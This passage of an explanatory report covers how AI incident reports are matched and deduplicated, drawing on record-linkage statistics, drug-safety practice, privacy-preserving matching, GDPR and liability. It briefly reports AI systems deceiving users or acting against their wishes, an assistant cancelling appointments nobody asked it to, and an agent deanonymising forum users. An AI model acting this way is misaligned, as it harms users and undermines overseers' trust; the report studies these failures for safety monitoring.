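The odds are about 146 to 1 against a match between two reports of the same kind of failure in the same model version and the same week, though many readers would find that agreement convincing. Around 100 of the million pairs would agree on all three fields by chance (0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 of them), and only one pair is a true match. The account name changes the result because almost no unrelated pair would share it. The storage account had the same effect when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their records.

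A field that disagrees multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/(1 − u) instead. If the two reports shared the account name, week and failure type but had different model versions, the odds would be about 24 to 1. That is still a probable match, but a rule requiring every field to agree would reject it. A blank field leaves the odds unchanged, so two nearly empty reports can be identical and still provide little evidence that they describe the same incident.

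The value of u should also depend on what the field contains. Asher and colleagues point out that Jane is about eight times as common a first name in the United States as Jana, so agreement on "Jana" is better evidence of a match than agreement on "Jane". The same applies to account names. If 1% of unrelated reports also named an account called "admin", agreement on that name would multiply the odds of a match by 60 instead of 600,000, leaving them at about 0.4 to 1.

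### When the clues overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, both among true matches and among non-matches. Asher and colleagues give the example of two different people called Mary, whose records will almost certainly also agree on sex. Multiplying the ratios for name and sex would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

AI incident reports probably have this problem badly. If a developer releases a faulty update on Monday, many unrelated deployers will report the same version, week and failure type. Suppose that half of the unrelated pairs that share a version also share a week, and 40% of those also share a failure type. The chance that an unrelated pair agrees on all three is then 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%, rather than the 0.01% assumed in the earlier calculation. Agreement on the three fields therefore multiplies the odds by 34 instead of 6,840.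 Even with the account name, the final odds are about 21 to 1 instead of 4,100 to 1.

Statisticians can include these connections between fields in the model. *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage* did so for duplicates in a client registry, and its model fitted the data much better than one that assumed the fields were independent. A new AI exchange may not have enough data for this at first. It could instead treat version, week and failure type as a single field, and count how often reports known to be unrelated agree on all three.

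Whether two reports match can depend on how other pairs match. If report A matches B, and B matches C, then A must match C, but a program that judges each pair separately can accept the first two matches and reject the third. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of the field, describes such results as impossible. These contradictions become a serious problem when a program has to sort thousands of reports into groups.

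### How drug safety finds duplicates

Drug regulators have used record linkage on incident reports for over a decade. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. Duplicates can arise when a doctor and a patient report the same reaction separately, or when several organisations find the same case in a medical journal. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* gives a duplicate rate of 2.5% for reports from 2000 to 2010, based on the half that had enough information to check. The rate was 11% for cases from published literature and 5% for deaths. AI incident databases rely on the press, so their duplicate rate is likely to be higher than the overall 2.5%.

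The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains VigiBase, looks for duplicates with a method called vigiMatch. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, describe a new version that works as follows:

1. It compares only reports that share at least one active substance and one broad class of reaction.
2. It scores how well the drugs, reactions, ages, sexes and dates agree. Agreement on a rare drug scores more than agreement on paracetamol, and blanks score nothing.
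3. It extracts further dates from the written descriptions and gives partial credit for near matches.
4. It rejects any pair whose ages, sexes and dates, taken together, count against a match.
5. A classifier trained on known duplicates combines the scores and flags pairs above a threshold. Drugs and vaccines have separate classifiers.

The fourth step would be useful for AI incidents. Without it, two patients who had the same common reaction to the same drug could be mistaken for one. Likewise, reports from two clinics of the same failure in the same model shouldn't count as one event unless some detail of the occasion also matches.

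| Measure | Old version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged pairs that were true duplicates | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Known duplicates found, across test sets | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |
| True duplicates found per billion random pairs | 1.85 | 2.63 | 28.75 |

The first row is based on one doctor's judgement of 100 flagged pairs per version. The new version had to examine 20.5 billion random pairs to flag 100 drug pairs. That 54% of its flagged pairs were true duplicates is impressive given how rare duplicates are, but a reviewer would still reject almost half of the flagged pairs. The test also left out reports on COVID-19 vaccines, which were unusually numerous and followed unusual patterns.

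The old version's worst errors came from its estimates of how often unrelated reports match by chance. It used worldwide figures for how common each drug and reaction was, although these differ greatly between countries. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it flagged 42,933 pairs, and none of the 15 that the doctor checked was a duplicate. Removing every suspected duplicate would have deleted 30% of that country's reports. The new version uses each country's own figures. It flagged 409 pairs there, and six of the 15 checked were duplicates. An AI exchange could make the same mistake in a country where most clinics use the same booking assistant, if it estimated u from countries where dozens are in use.

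Barrett and colleagues also found that official case numbers can be unreliable. One VigiBase field holds the number a case had when another organisation sent it on, and in a preliminary check only about 76% of the links based on this field were correct. Some organisations use plain numbers that others may also use, so the new version accepts only numbers that begin with a recognised country prefix. The record number in the clinic's example, CLINIC-0017, would need a similar prefix before anyone could rely on it outside the clinic.

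### Observed and expected reports

Drug-safety analysts also look for signals, which are combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than chance would explain. In the simplest method, the number of reports of a combination expected by chance is the number that name the drug, multiplied by the number that name the reaction, divided by the total number of reports.

The same calculation works for a model version and a type of failure. Suppose an exchange holds 10,000 reports, of which 500 name a certain version and 200 describe an assistant that acted on a question. If the two were unrelated, about 10 reports (500 × 200 / 10,000) should have both features. If 40 do, the combination is four times as common as expected, which is a good reason to investigate. But the exchange has to remove duplicates first, because if 31 of the 40 reports describe one famous incident, there are only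 10 separate incidents, about as many as expected.

*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) covers methods for detecting signals and for measuring their strength. Both kinds of method need a good estimate of the expected count. Neither establishes a cause, so analysts go back to the individual cases. *Drug-Drug Interactions Leading to Adverse Drug Reactions with Rivaroxaban* suggests checking whether the timing is plausible, whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether something else could explain it. For an AI incident, the second check would be whether the failures stopped after the developer withdrew the update.

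### Matching by text

Most AI incident reports are prose, with few fields to compare. A program can still compare them using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "The assistant cancelled a booking" and "an appointment vanished after the bot replied" would get fairly similar lists, though they share almost no words.

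Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested a program that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to each new report, using 3,805 reports and 815 incidents from AIID. The right incident was among the top three 98.2% of the time when the program used titles and descriptions, and 77.2% of the time when it used titles alone. The figure for a conventional keyword search was 58.4%.

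This would save AIID's editors a lot of searching, but their job is harder than the test, in which every report belonged to an incident already in the database. A ranking has a top three even when none of them match, so an editor still has to notice when a report describes something new. News articles about one event also tend to repeat the same names, places and quotations, while the clinic's note about a calendar error and the developer's log entry would have much less in common. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that matching reports by similar wording can miss a shared cause that the reports don't describe.

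*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attempts to sort 264,776 news reports, mostly in English and Chinese, by incident. Its program extracts facts from each report, such as the people involved, the AI system, the date and the outcome. For each report, it then retrieves the 150 others closest in full text and the 150 closest in extracted facts, and a trained model predicts whether each retrieved report describes the same incident.

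On the test data, the model found 82.2% of the true pairs, but only 50.6% of the pairs it called matches were correct. Its overall accuracy of 96.3% means very little, because so few of the test pairs were true matches that a program that answered "different" every time would have scored about 96.2%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a matching tool, and the share of its matches that are correct is more useful.

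Grouping made the errors worse at first because the team let matches form chains. If A and C both matched B, all three went into the same group, and one group grew to more than 260,000 reports. The team then required each new report to match every report already in the group. The largest group shrank to 151 reports, and the groups scored 0.895 against AIID and AIAAIC's own groupings, where 1 is a perfect score. The stricter rule also split some incidents across more than one group, producing 476 groups where there should have been 351.

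Language models can make the final judgement instead. *Whose Risks Count?* used Claude Opus 5.5 to combine records from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. It first joined records that cited the same article. It then collected records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, and the model divided them into incidents. For riskier merges, such as joining two records that human editors had kept apart, the model judged the pair again in two fresh runs, and the majority decided. This produced 9,001 incidents. The team checked the model's labels, such as the type of risk, against a human coder's, but did not test whether the records were grouped correctly.

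The repeated runs protect against random errors more than against consistent misunderstandings, because the model is likely to misread a given record the same way each time. A second model from another developer, or a person, would be a more independent check.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) illustrates a different risk, that of merging separate events. It collected posts on X that appeared to show AI systems deceiving users or acting against their wishes, and reduced 895 credible posts to 698 incidents. One step merged groups of posts that named the same product and the same action within 60 days, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if their texts were similar enough. This catches duplicate reports of one event that people described in different words. But posts by two strangers who each lost files to the same product in the same month could also meet the rule, and the program would then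 treat a same-pattern match as a same-event match. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand and acknowledge that their count could be too high or too low.

### Popular models fail in many places

Comparing two records works best for same-event matches. A same-cause match depends on whether a group of incidents is larger than chance would produce, and widely used models produce large groups by chance.

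Suppose 10,000 deployers use one model, and each has a 1% chance each month that its assistant cancels something it shouldn't, for reasons particular to that deployer. On average, about 100 deployers will have such an incident each month, and the number will usually be between 80 and 120. The incidents at the travel agency, the clinic and the shop would not stand out among them. Three matching complaints about a model with 20 deployers would be much more striking.

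Agreement on a rare value also counts for more in the calculation with m and u. If 60% of all reports name the leading model, agreement on that model multiplies the odds of a match by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60). If 0.1% of reports name a rarely used version, agreement on that version multiplies the odds by 950 (0.95/0.001).

A model may appear in many incident reports because it fails often or because many people use it. To tell which, analysts need a denominator, a figure for the model's total use. The shop and the clinic could each count their own conversations, but usually only the developer knows the total for a model, and existing repositories don't have it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and states that its data cannot support estimates of failure rates. Among the events where a generative agent acted, 54% of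 those involving fully autonomous systems caused real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. This doesn't establish that autonomy is more dangerous, because most of the assistant cases reached the registry in a different way, through researchers who had demonstrated a weakness before anyone was hurt.

Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* argues, using healthcare examples, that each choice of denominator gives a different rate for the same harms and implies a different view of who is responsible. The clinic's assistant wrongly cancelled two appointments in 200 conversations, a failure rate of 1%. If it cancelled only 10 appointments in total, 20% of its cancellations were wrong. The assistant seems fairly reliable at 1%, but a 20% rate suggests that the clinic should never have let it cancel appointments.

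Comparing the observed number of reports with the expected number, as drug regulators do, partly avoids the need for usage figures. A popular model has more reports of every kind, which raises both numbers. But the method can only find failures that are unusually common for a model relative to its other failures, so a model that was equally bad at everything would produce no signal.

### Publicity produces clusters

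AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. People used AI more in 2025, but AIID editor Atherton attributed the rise partly to greater media scrutiny, Booth reported in TIME.

Publicity can produce many reports of one event, a problem that good duplicate detection solves. About 30% of incidents in Zhang and colleagues' data had a single report, but *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced AIID, predicted thousands of reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes alone.

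Publicity can lead people to find separate incidents that had gone unnoticed. Anthropic's review in July 2026, for example, followed OpenAI's announcement but found incidents from as early as April. A chart by date of discovery would show a spike in July that a chart by date of occurrence would not, and an analyst might look for something that went wrong that month. Records therefore need both dates.

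An active publisher can similarly change the measured rate of harm without any change in how agents behave. In the Kumar and colleagues registry, 24% of the 336 events where a generative agent acted caused real harm. That share rises to 31% without the events from one security website, and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

The best check is a comparison group exposed to the same publicity. If a news story about wrongful cancellations made every clinic look through its calendar, reports should rise among clinics on the old model version as well as the new one. A much larger rise on the new version would suggest that the update was a cause. This check is less reliable if the story named the new version, because clinics that use it would search harder.

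### When a person should confirm a match

How sure a matcher needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Accepting a match makes sense when

odds of a match > cost of a false match / cost of a missed match

If wrongly merging two records is 100 times as bad as leaving a duplicate, records should be merged only if the odds that they match are above 100 to 1. The pair with the shared account name would pass at 4,100 to 1, but allowing for overlapping clues reduces the odds to 21 to 1, which is below the threshold.

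For counting incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* treats a false match as the worse mistake, because a missed one leaves a duplicate while "a wrong merge erases an incident". That seems right, particularly as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) judges that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. For a warning, a missed match is the worse mistake. If the developer asks the shop to check its refunds and finds no connection, the shop has lost an hour, whereas it may lose thousands of pounds if nobody asks. The developer could reasonably send a warning when the odds of a connection are 1 to 10, provided that the warning describes the connection as possible and the shop doesn't receive 50 of them a week.

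Fellegi and Sunter's method sets two thresholds. It accepts pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for any two chosen error rates, this rule sends as few pairs as possible to human review. Keeping that number low matters because reviewers tire. An earlier evaluation of vigiMatch, which Barrett and colleagues cite, found that human assessors overwhelmed by false alarms had wrongly rejected true duplicates.

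Kumar and colleagues were able to have a curator review every proposed link because they had only 602 candidate records, which they merged into 487. The RiskNet model classified 14,959 pairs as matches in its test alone. Checking them at two minutes each would take one person about 500 hours.

An exchange with limited staff should choose which matches a person reviews based on the consequences of each match as well as its score. A program can add a tentative link between two records by itself, since anyone can remove the link later. A person should confirm the match before anyone deletes a record, names a supplier as the cause or tells a victim whose system was responsible. This applies even if the odds look overwhelming, because they depend on estimates of how often details agree between reports of the same incident (m) and between reports of different incidents (u), and those estimates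 may be wrong for an unusual case.

The reviewer will usually learn more by asking both organisations for one more fact, such as the account name or the exact minute of the incident, than by rereading the two reports. In the first calculation, around 100 unrelated pairs agreed on version, week and failure type, and their descriptions might all sound alike. If neither organisation wants to reveal the extra fact, they may be able to compare encrypted versions of it.

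## How can incidents be compared without exposing people's data?

Some methods let two organisations find out whether they both hold a certain account name without showing each other their lists. These methods work for any value both sides have recorded identically, such as a request number or a credential. They don't work for descriptions of what went wrong, which someone usually has to read.

### What a trace gives away

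In the clinic's case, the receptionist's question probably contains the patient's name and the reason for the appointment. The trace may also include the clinic's calendar key and the assistant's system prompt, which its supplier may regard as a trade secret. If the assistant read emails to answer the question, the trace also contains the words of people who don't know that the clinic uses AI.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and the typical user had revealed some within the first 14% of their history. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined WildChat, a collection of a million chatbot conversations that had supposedly been stripped of identifiers. Software still detected personal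 identifiers in over 70% of the queries. The two percentages aren't comparable because the studies used different definitions and detectors, but an exchange should assume that many of the traces it receives contain personal data.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal basis before it shares such information. Consent is rarely practical, because the clinic would have to ask everyone the trace mentions. A more likely basis is "legitimate interest", which requires the clinic to show that sharing is necessary and that its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest*, even security work has to pass both tests, and large-scale analysis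 of people's communications makes the second harder. A short record of one incident should pass much more easily than a bulk upload of conversations. Health details also need a separate exemption.

The purpose of the comparison matters too, because the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The clinic collected its patients' details to run appointments, and the European Commission advises checking that any new purpose is compatible with the original one. The regulation treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. This probably makes counting similar failures easier to justify than working out which supplier caused one of them.

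Data minimisation limits what the clinic may send. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* advises using personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means", and keeping it for as short a time as possible. If a disguised account name is enough to find the match, the clinic will struggle to justify sending the real one. It will also struggle to justify keeping every conversation for years in case an incident comes to light. A reasonable compromise is to delete routine traces on schedule and keep traces longer only if they are connected to a report.

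If the developer is outside the EU, the clinic also has to follow the rules on transfers abroad. These allow a transfer if the Commission has recognised the other country's protection as adequate, or if the parties adopt safeguards such as standard contract terms. A&O Shearman notes that a company may have a legitimate interest in complying with a foreign regulator's request if it would otherwise face penalties under foreign law, but it still has to weigh the effect on the people concerned before disclosing anything.

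### Personal to one organisation, anonymous to another

In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. That depends on whether the holder could realistically identify the person. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* describes the ruling as immediately relevant to transfers abroad.

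An exchange might hope to avoid the GDPR by receiving only codes, but this is harder than it sounds. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, sets out several limits:

- The sender can still identify the person, so its own duties continue. In the 2025 case, these included telling people who would receive their data. The clinic's privacy notice should therefore mention the exchange before any incident happens.
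- If the exchange compares records on the clinic's behalf, the data is as personal for the exchange as for the clinic. An independent body is judged by what it could find out itself.
- If the exchange is likely to pass a record to someone who may be able to identify the person, the data is personal for the exchange too. A request number would often have this effect, because the developer can use it to open the conversation.
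- A contract that forbids recipients to identify anyone helps, but doesn't count as a legal prohibition.

The draft also conflicts with matching more directly. One of its three tests for anonymous data is "No Linkage", which data is likely to pass if nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere, but a field is useful for matching only if somebody has recorded it elsewhere. Data that fails the test needs further analysis and isn't automatically personal, but an exchange would be unwise to assume that its matching fields are anonymous.

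EU law on pseudonymised data may change. Under a September draft described in Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026), pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. That position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

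### Removing names

Organisations have five main ways to compare sensitive records. The first four are ordered roughly by how well they protect the data. The fifth lets one trusted body see the records in return for better matching.

| Method | What it reveals, and to whom | What it can match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing names | The remaining text, to every recipient | Whatever identifiers remain, and similar stories |
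| Plain hash | Codes against which anyone can test guesses | Identical values |
| Keyed hash | Codes against which key-holders can test guesses | Identical values, or similar spellings with a special encoding |
| Private set intersection | Shared values and the length of each list, to the participants | Identical values |
| Trusted body | Both full records, to that body | Anything, including similar stories |

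Removing names is the easiest method, but it protects people less than it used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest, at $1 to $4 per person. These people had not tried to hide their identities, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who had.

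A second test is closer to the situation of an incident exchange, because it used records that a company had redacted for publication. Anthropic had released transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 transcripts that discussed their past research, and suggested a name for 11. Lermen and colleagues checked these by hand and judged nine correct, though they could not fully verify them. The clinic's trace contains much less text than an interview, but a small clinic's name, a date and an unusual treatment could be enough to identify a patient.

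Redacted text can reveal a lot about people even if nobody works out their names. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked a language model to infer facts about 1,057 users from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify the age group of anyone aged 45 or over. An investigator who used a model this way to guess who had complained could therefore expose one person and wrongly suspect another.

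### When redaction destroys the match

Redaction can also remove the details that would have connected two reports. This could happen if the clinic's lawyer, worried about the patient, edits the record before it goes to the exchange.

| Field | Original | After editing | What the developer loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:17 UTC | March 2026 | At 1,000 calls a second, about 2.7 billion calls now fit |
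| Model version | example-model-2026-03-02 | Example model | It can't tell whether the failure followed Monday's update |
| Request number | 7f3a91 | Removed | It can't look up the call |
| Effect | Treatment delayed | Treatment delayed | Nothing |

The edits also weaken comparisons with other organisations' reports. In the earlier calculation, the odds were 4,100 to 1 in favour of a match when two reports agreed on version, week, failure type and account name. Suppose both reports instead give a model name that 60% of all reports share, a month rather than a week, and no account name. If agreement on the month multiplies the odds by 12, the odds become about 3,300 to 1 against a match (0.000001 × 1.6 × 12 × 16). Roughly 2,400 unrelated pairs would agree equally well.

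Better software can't match records once someone has removed the fields that link them. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a way to link patients' records across hospitals without revealing identities. The method skips linking if the necessary fields are missing. They were missing from the paper's own dataset, so the researchers could not test how well the linking worked.

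The clinic's lawyer removed details about the software, although the patient's name and medical history were the greater risk. A model version doesn't identify a patient, and an exact time might do so only for someone who can also see the clinic's calendar. When redacting reports for matching, organisations should start with descriptions of people and keep technical details wherever possible. If a detail is both useful and sensitive, such as an account name, the clinic can disguise it instead of deleting it.

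### Replacing values with hashes

A hash function always turns the same value into the same code, so two organisations can compare codes instead of the values. Nobody can run the function backwards, but someone who has a code can try to find the original value by hashing every possible value until one produces the same code.

Hashed phone numbers, for example, are easy to reverse. Suppose an attacker knows the country and the first digits of its mobile numbers, leaving nine digits to guess, or a billion possibilities. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second, an assumed speed, would try them all in 100 seconds. The attacker could save the results and reverse any hashed mobile number from that country by looking it up. The EDPB's draft treats codes this easy to reverse as plainly not anonymous.

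A credential made of 32 random letters and digits has about 6 × 10⁴⁹ possible values, and the same computer would need around 10³⁵ years to try them all. OpenAI and Hugging Face could therefore have compared plain hashes of such credentials with little risk. Hashes of account names are less safe because people choose words for them, so an attacker can start with a list of likely names.

Hashed values also match only if the originals were written identically. "07700 900123" and "+44 7700 900123" are the same phone number but produce unrelated codes. An evidence standard would need to specify how to write each type of value before hashing it.

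A keyed hash adds a secret key to the calculation, so an outsider who steals only the codes can't test guesses. Members of the exchange still can, because they all hold the key in order to produce comparable codes. If 200 companies share one key, one careless employee could expose the phone numbers in everyone's reports. Even without the key, anyone who sees the codes can count how often each one occurs. A code that appears in a third of all reports probably stands for something common, such as "admin".

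Keyed hashes can also match names with small spelling differences by using an encoding called a Bloom filter. The program splits a name into overlapping pairs of characters. For each pair, it uses several hash functions to choose a few positions in a long row of zeros and change them to ones. Similar names change many of the same positions. For example, "bookbot" contains five different pairs and "bookbot2" contains those five plus one more, so their similarity is about 0.91 (2 × 5 / (5 + 6)), where 1 means identical. Comparing the two encoded rows gives roughly the same score.

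This tolerance makes the encoding easier to attack. *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) notes that Bloom filters are widely used to link records, but that attackers can sometimes work out the original values. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) reports that researchers have recovered surnames from Bloom filters, and that the risk is greatest when there are few possible values and the attacker has background knowledge. The names of AI suppliers to clinics would meet both conditions, because there would be few of them and most people in the trade could list them.

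### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the values they have in common without revealing the others. For example, if a company has suffered an intrusion and a developer suspects its own agents were responsible, the two could use this method to find which outside accounts appear in both their logs.

| Victim's list | Developer's list |
| --- | --- |
| docs-mirror | amber-fox |
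| lindqvist | docs-mirror |
| nightbus | relay-07 |

One common method works like this:

1. Both sides use the same public function H to turn each name x into a large number, H(x). The victim chooses a secret number a, and the developer chooses a secret number b.
2. The victim raises each of its numbers to the power a, keeps the remainder after dividing by an agreed large prime, and sends the results to the developer.
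3. The developer raises these results to the power b in the same way and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own numbers raised to the power b.
4. The victim raises the developer's numbers to the power a and compares the two sets of results.

The comparison works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

The account "docs-mirror" therefore gives the same result on both sides, while the other four names give results that look random. The victim learns that both lists include "docs-mirror" and that the developer listed three accounts. Until the victim tells it about the match, the developer learns only that the victim also listed three. Neither can test guesses against the other's list on its own computer, because that would require the other side's secret number.

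A dishonest participant can still put guesses on its list. For example, a rival could list a company's known accounts to find out whether the company had suffered an incident. Limiting the length of lists helps. If each list can hold only 1,000 values, trying a billion phone numbers would take a million comparisons, which the other side would surely notice.

Private set intersection is a form of secure multi-party computation. According to *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025), such methods offer provable privacy when linking records but generally need a lot of computing and communication, so most projects use less demanding encodings such as Bloom filters. These demands should matter much less for incidents than for national health records, because an organisation investigating one incident might have only a few hundred values to compare.

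Exact matching can allow for differences between clocks. The clinic and the calendar provider recorded the cancellation four seconds apart. If the clinic creates 11 entries, combining its account name with each second from five seconds before its own recorded time to five seconds after, one of them will match the provider's entry.

The same method doesn't work for written descriptions. "Calendar error cancels appointment" and "Model acts without instruction after update" describe the same event but share no identical value that could be matched. Replacing both with a category code such as "unrequested action" would match them, but it would also produce thousands of false matches. More elaborate secure computation can score how similar two encrypted texts are, but someone would still have to read the best candidates to know whether they described the same event.

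The GDPR still applies when these methods are used. The clinic is using patients' data for a new purpose, even if the calendar provider never sees their names, so it needs a legal basis. The methods should, however, make data minimisation easier to demonstrate.

### A body that sees both sides

A trusted body that holds both full records can recognise that the clinic's calendar fault and the developer's unexpected model call are the same event. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes already rely on a body that receives more detail than it publishes. But a breach or a dishonest employee could expose everyone's records at once. Longpre and colleagues avoided this risk in FLARE-AI by keeping no central store of reports.

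The body can reduce this risk by collecting less data. It could first compare short records in which identifiers are disguised, then ask for traces only when two records match or nearly match. For the clinic and the developer, this might mean reading two traces instead of storing millions. The body could analyse the traces with an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with its attack logs, and delete them after recording the result. It should also store the short records separately from the traces, because under the EDPB's draft, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts entirely as personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately.

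This arrangement will miss some matches. If the short records share no values and their descriptions don't resemble each other, the body will never ask for the traces that would have connected them. To find those cases, an exchange has to let somebody read more than the short records, and it should tell the people who send reports that it does so.

### Evidence that is illegal or dangerous to share

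Disguising identities doesn't help when the content itself is the problem, most clearly with child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated, which may be illegal even to hold. Child safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that reporting forms could lead people to distribute such material by accident. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and marked only the AI Incident Database as giving guidance on this, although Google's programme directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

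Organisations can match these incidents without circulating the images. A deployer could report the material to the proper authority and give the exchange only the model version, access channel, time and request number. A reporter shouldn't keep the file just to calculate its hash. An authority that may lawfully hold the image can calculate the hash and tell others whether two reports involve the same file.

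Some traces would help attackers. If a model has explained how to make a weapon, removing the user's name leaves the instructions intact. A prompt that reliably makes payment assistants send money to strangers is also dangerous until the affected companies fix the flaw. Stolen credentials are easier to handle because the owner can cancel them before sharing anything.

In most of these cases, the exchange can share the facts that identify an incident separately from the method used to cause it. Members could receive the model version, dates and affected tools immediately, and the prompt only after a repair, with a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit further sharing. Open-weight models need more caution, because a developer can publish a corrected version but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. With these models, the full prompt may have to stay with a few investigators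 indefinitely.

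## How does liability shape what organisations record and share?

Disguising names protects the people in an incident record, but someone suing the organisation that wrote it can still ask a court for the record, and a regulator can demand it. Organisations therefore have a reason to write little about their AI systems' failures and to share even less. The legal risk will probably affect explanations of what went wrong much more than the times, versions and request numbers that investigators need for matching incidents.

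### Why a company might write less

When Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, he hoped that companies and governments would collect and share their own records. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes much of companies' reluctance to liability. A person who sues for damages has to show that harm occurred, and an incident record describes that harm. The plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain the record during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, so the companies that understand AI failures best are also the most reluctant to document them.

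The developer in the earlier example might write in an internal note that Monday's update makes the model treat questions as orders. The note would help the clinic, the travel agency and the shop, but it would also help a patient who sued over her delayed treatment. She could prove the cancellation from the clinic's calendar, but the note would also give her evidence of the cause and, if testers had seen the problem before release, of the developer's knowledge of it. That knowledge matters most in a negligence claim, where she has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In a strict liability claim, she has to show that the product was defective, however careful the developer was.

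Matching can make the note more damaging. US courts often admit evidence of other incidents that are substantially similar to the plaintiff's, and a same-cause match could help establish that similarity. The developer may face little legal risk from one cancelled appointment, but much more if a document connects it to unwanted tickets and mistaken refunds.

McGregor supports his argument with recent cases. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits were pending. The chatbot company Character.AI settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. One of these may be Florida's, which includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the complaint, the state's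 Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous. Internal records could support or undermine that allegation.

The legal risk has grown. Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that US courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, outside the usual liability rules for products. But McGregor's cases don't show that companies with fewer safety records pay less. A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and a settlement doesn't establish whether the company would have lost.

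Companies also benefit from their own records. Suppose, using invented figures, that writing up a fault would add £5 million to the damages a developer pays if someone sues successfully, and that a successful lawsuit has a 2% chance. The expected cost of the write-up is £100,000. If it has a 10% chance of preventing a second incident that would cost the developer £2 million, its expected benefit is £200,000, so the developer should write it. Now suppose that sending the write-up to every deployer raises the chance of a successful lawsuit to 4%. That adds another £100,000 in expected cost, while most of the extra benefit goes to the deployers, so in this example liability discourages the developer from sharing the write-up but not from making it.

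Missing records can also hurt a company in court. After the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 states warned OpenAI that it could face court sanctions if it failed to preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. These rules make it risky to lose records, but they don't require companies to write a frank explanation of what the records show.

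### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on product liability, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these claims yet.

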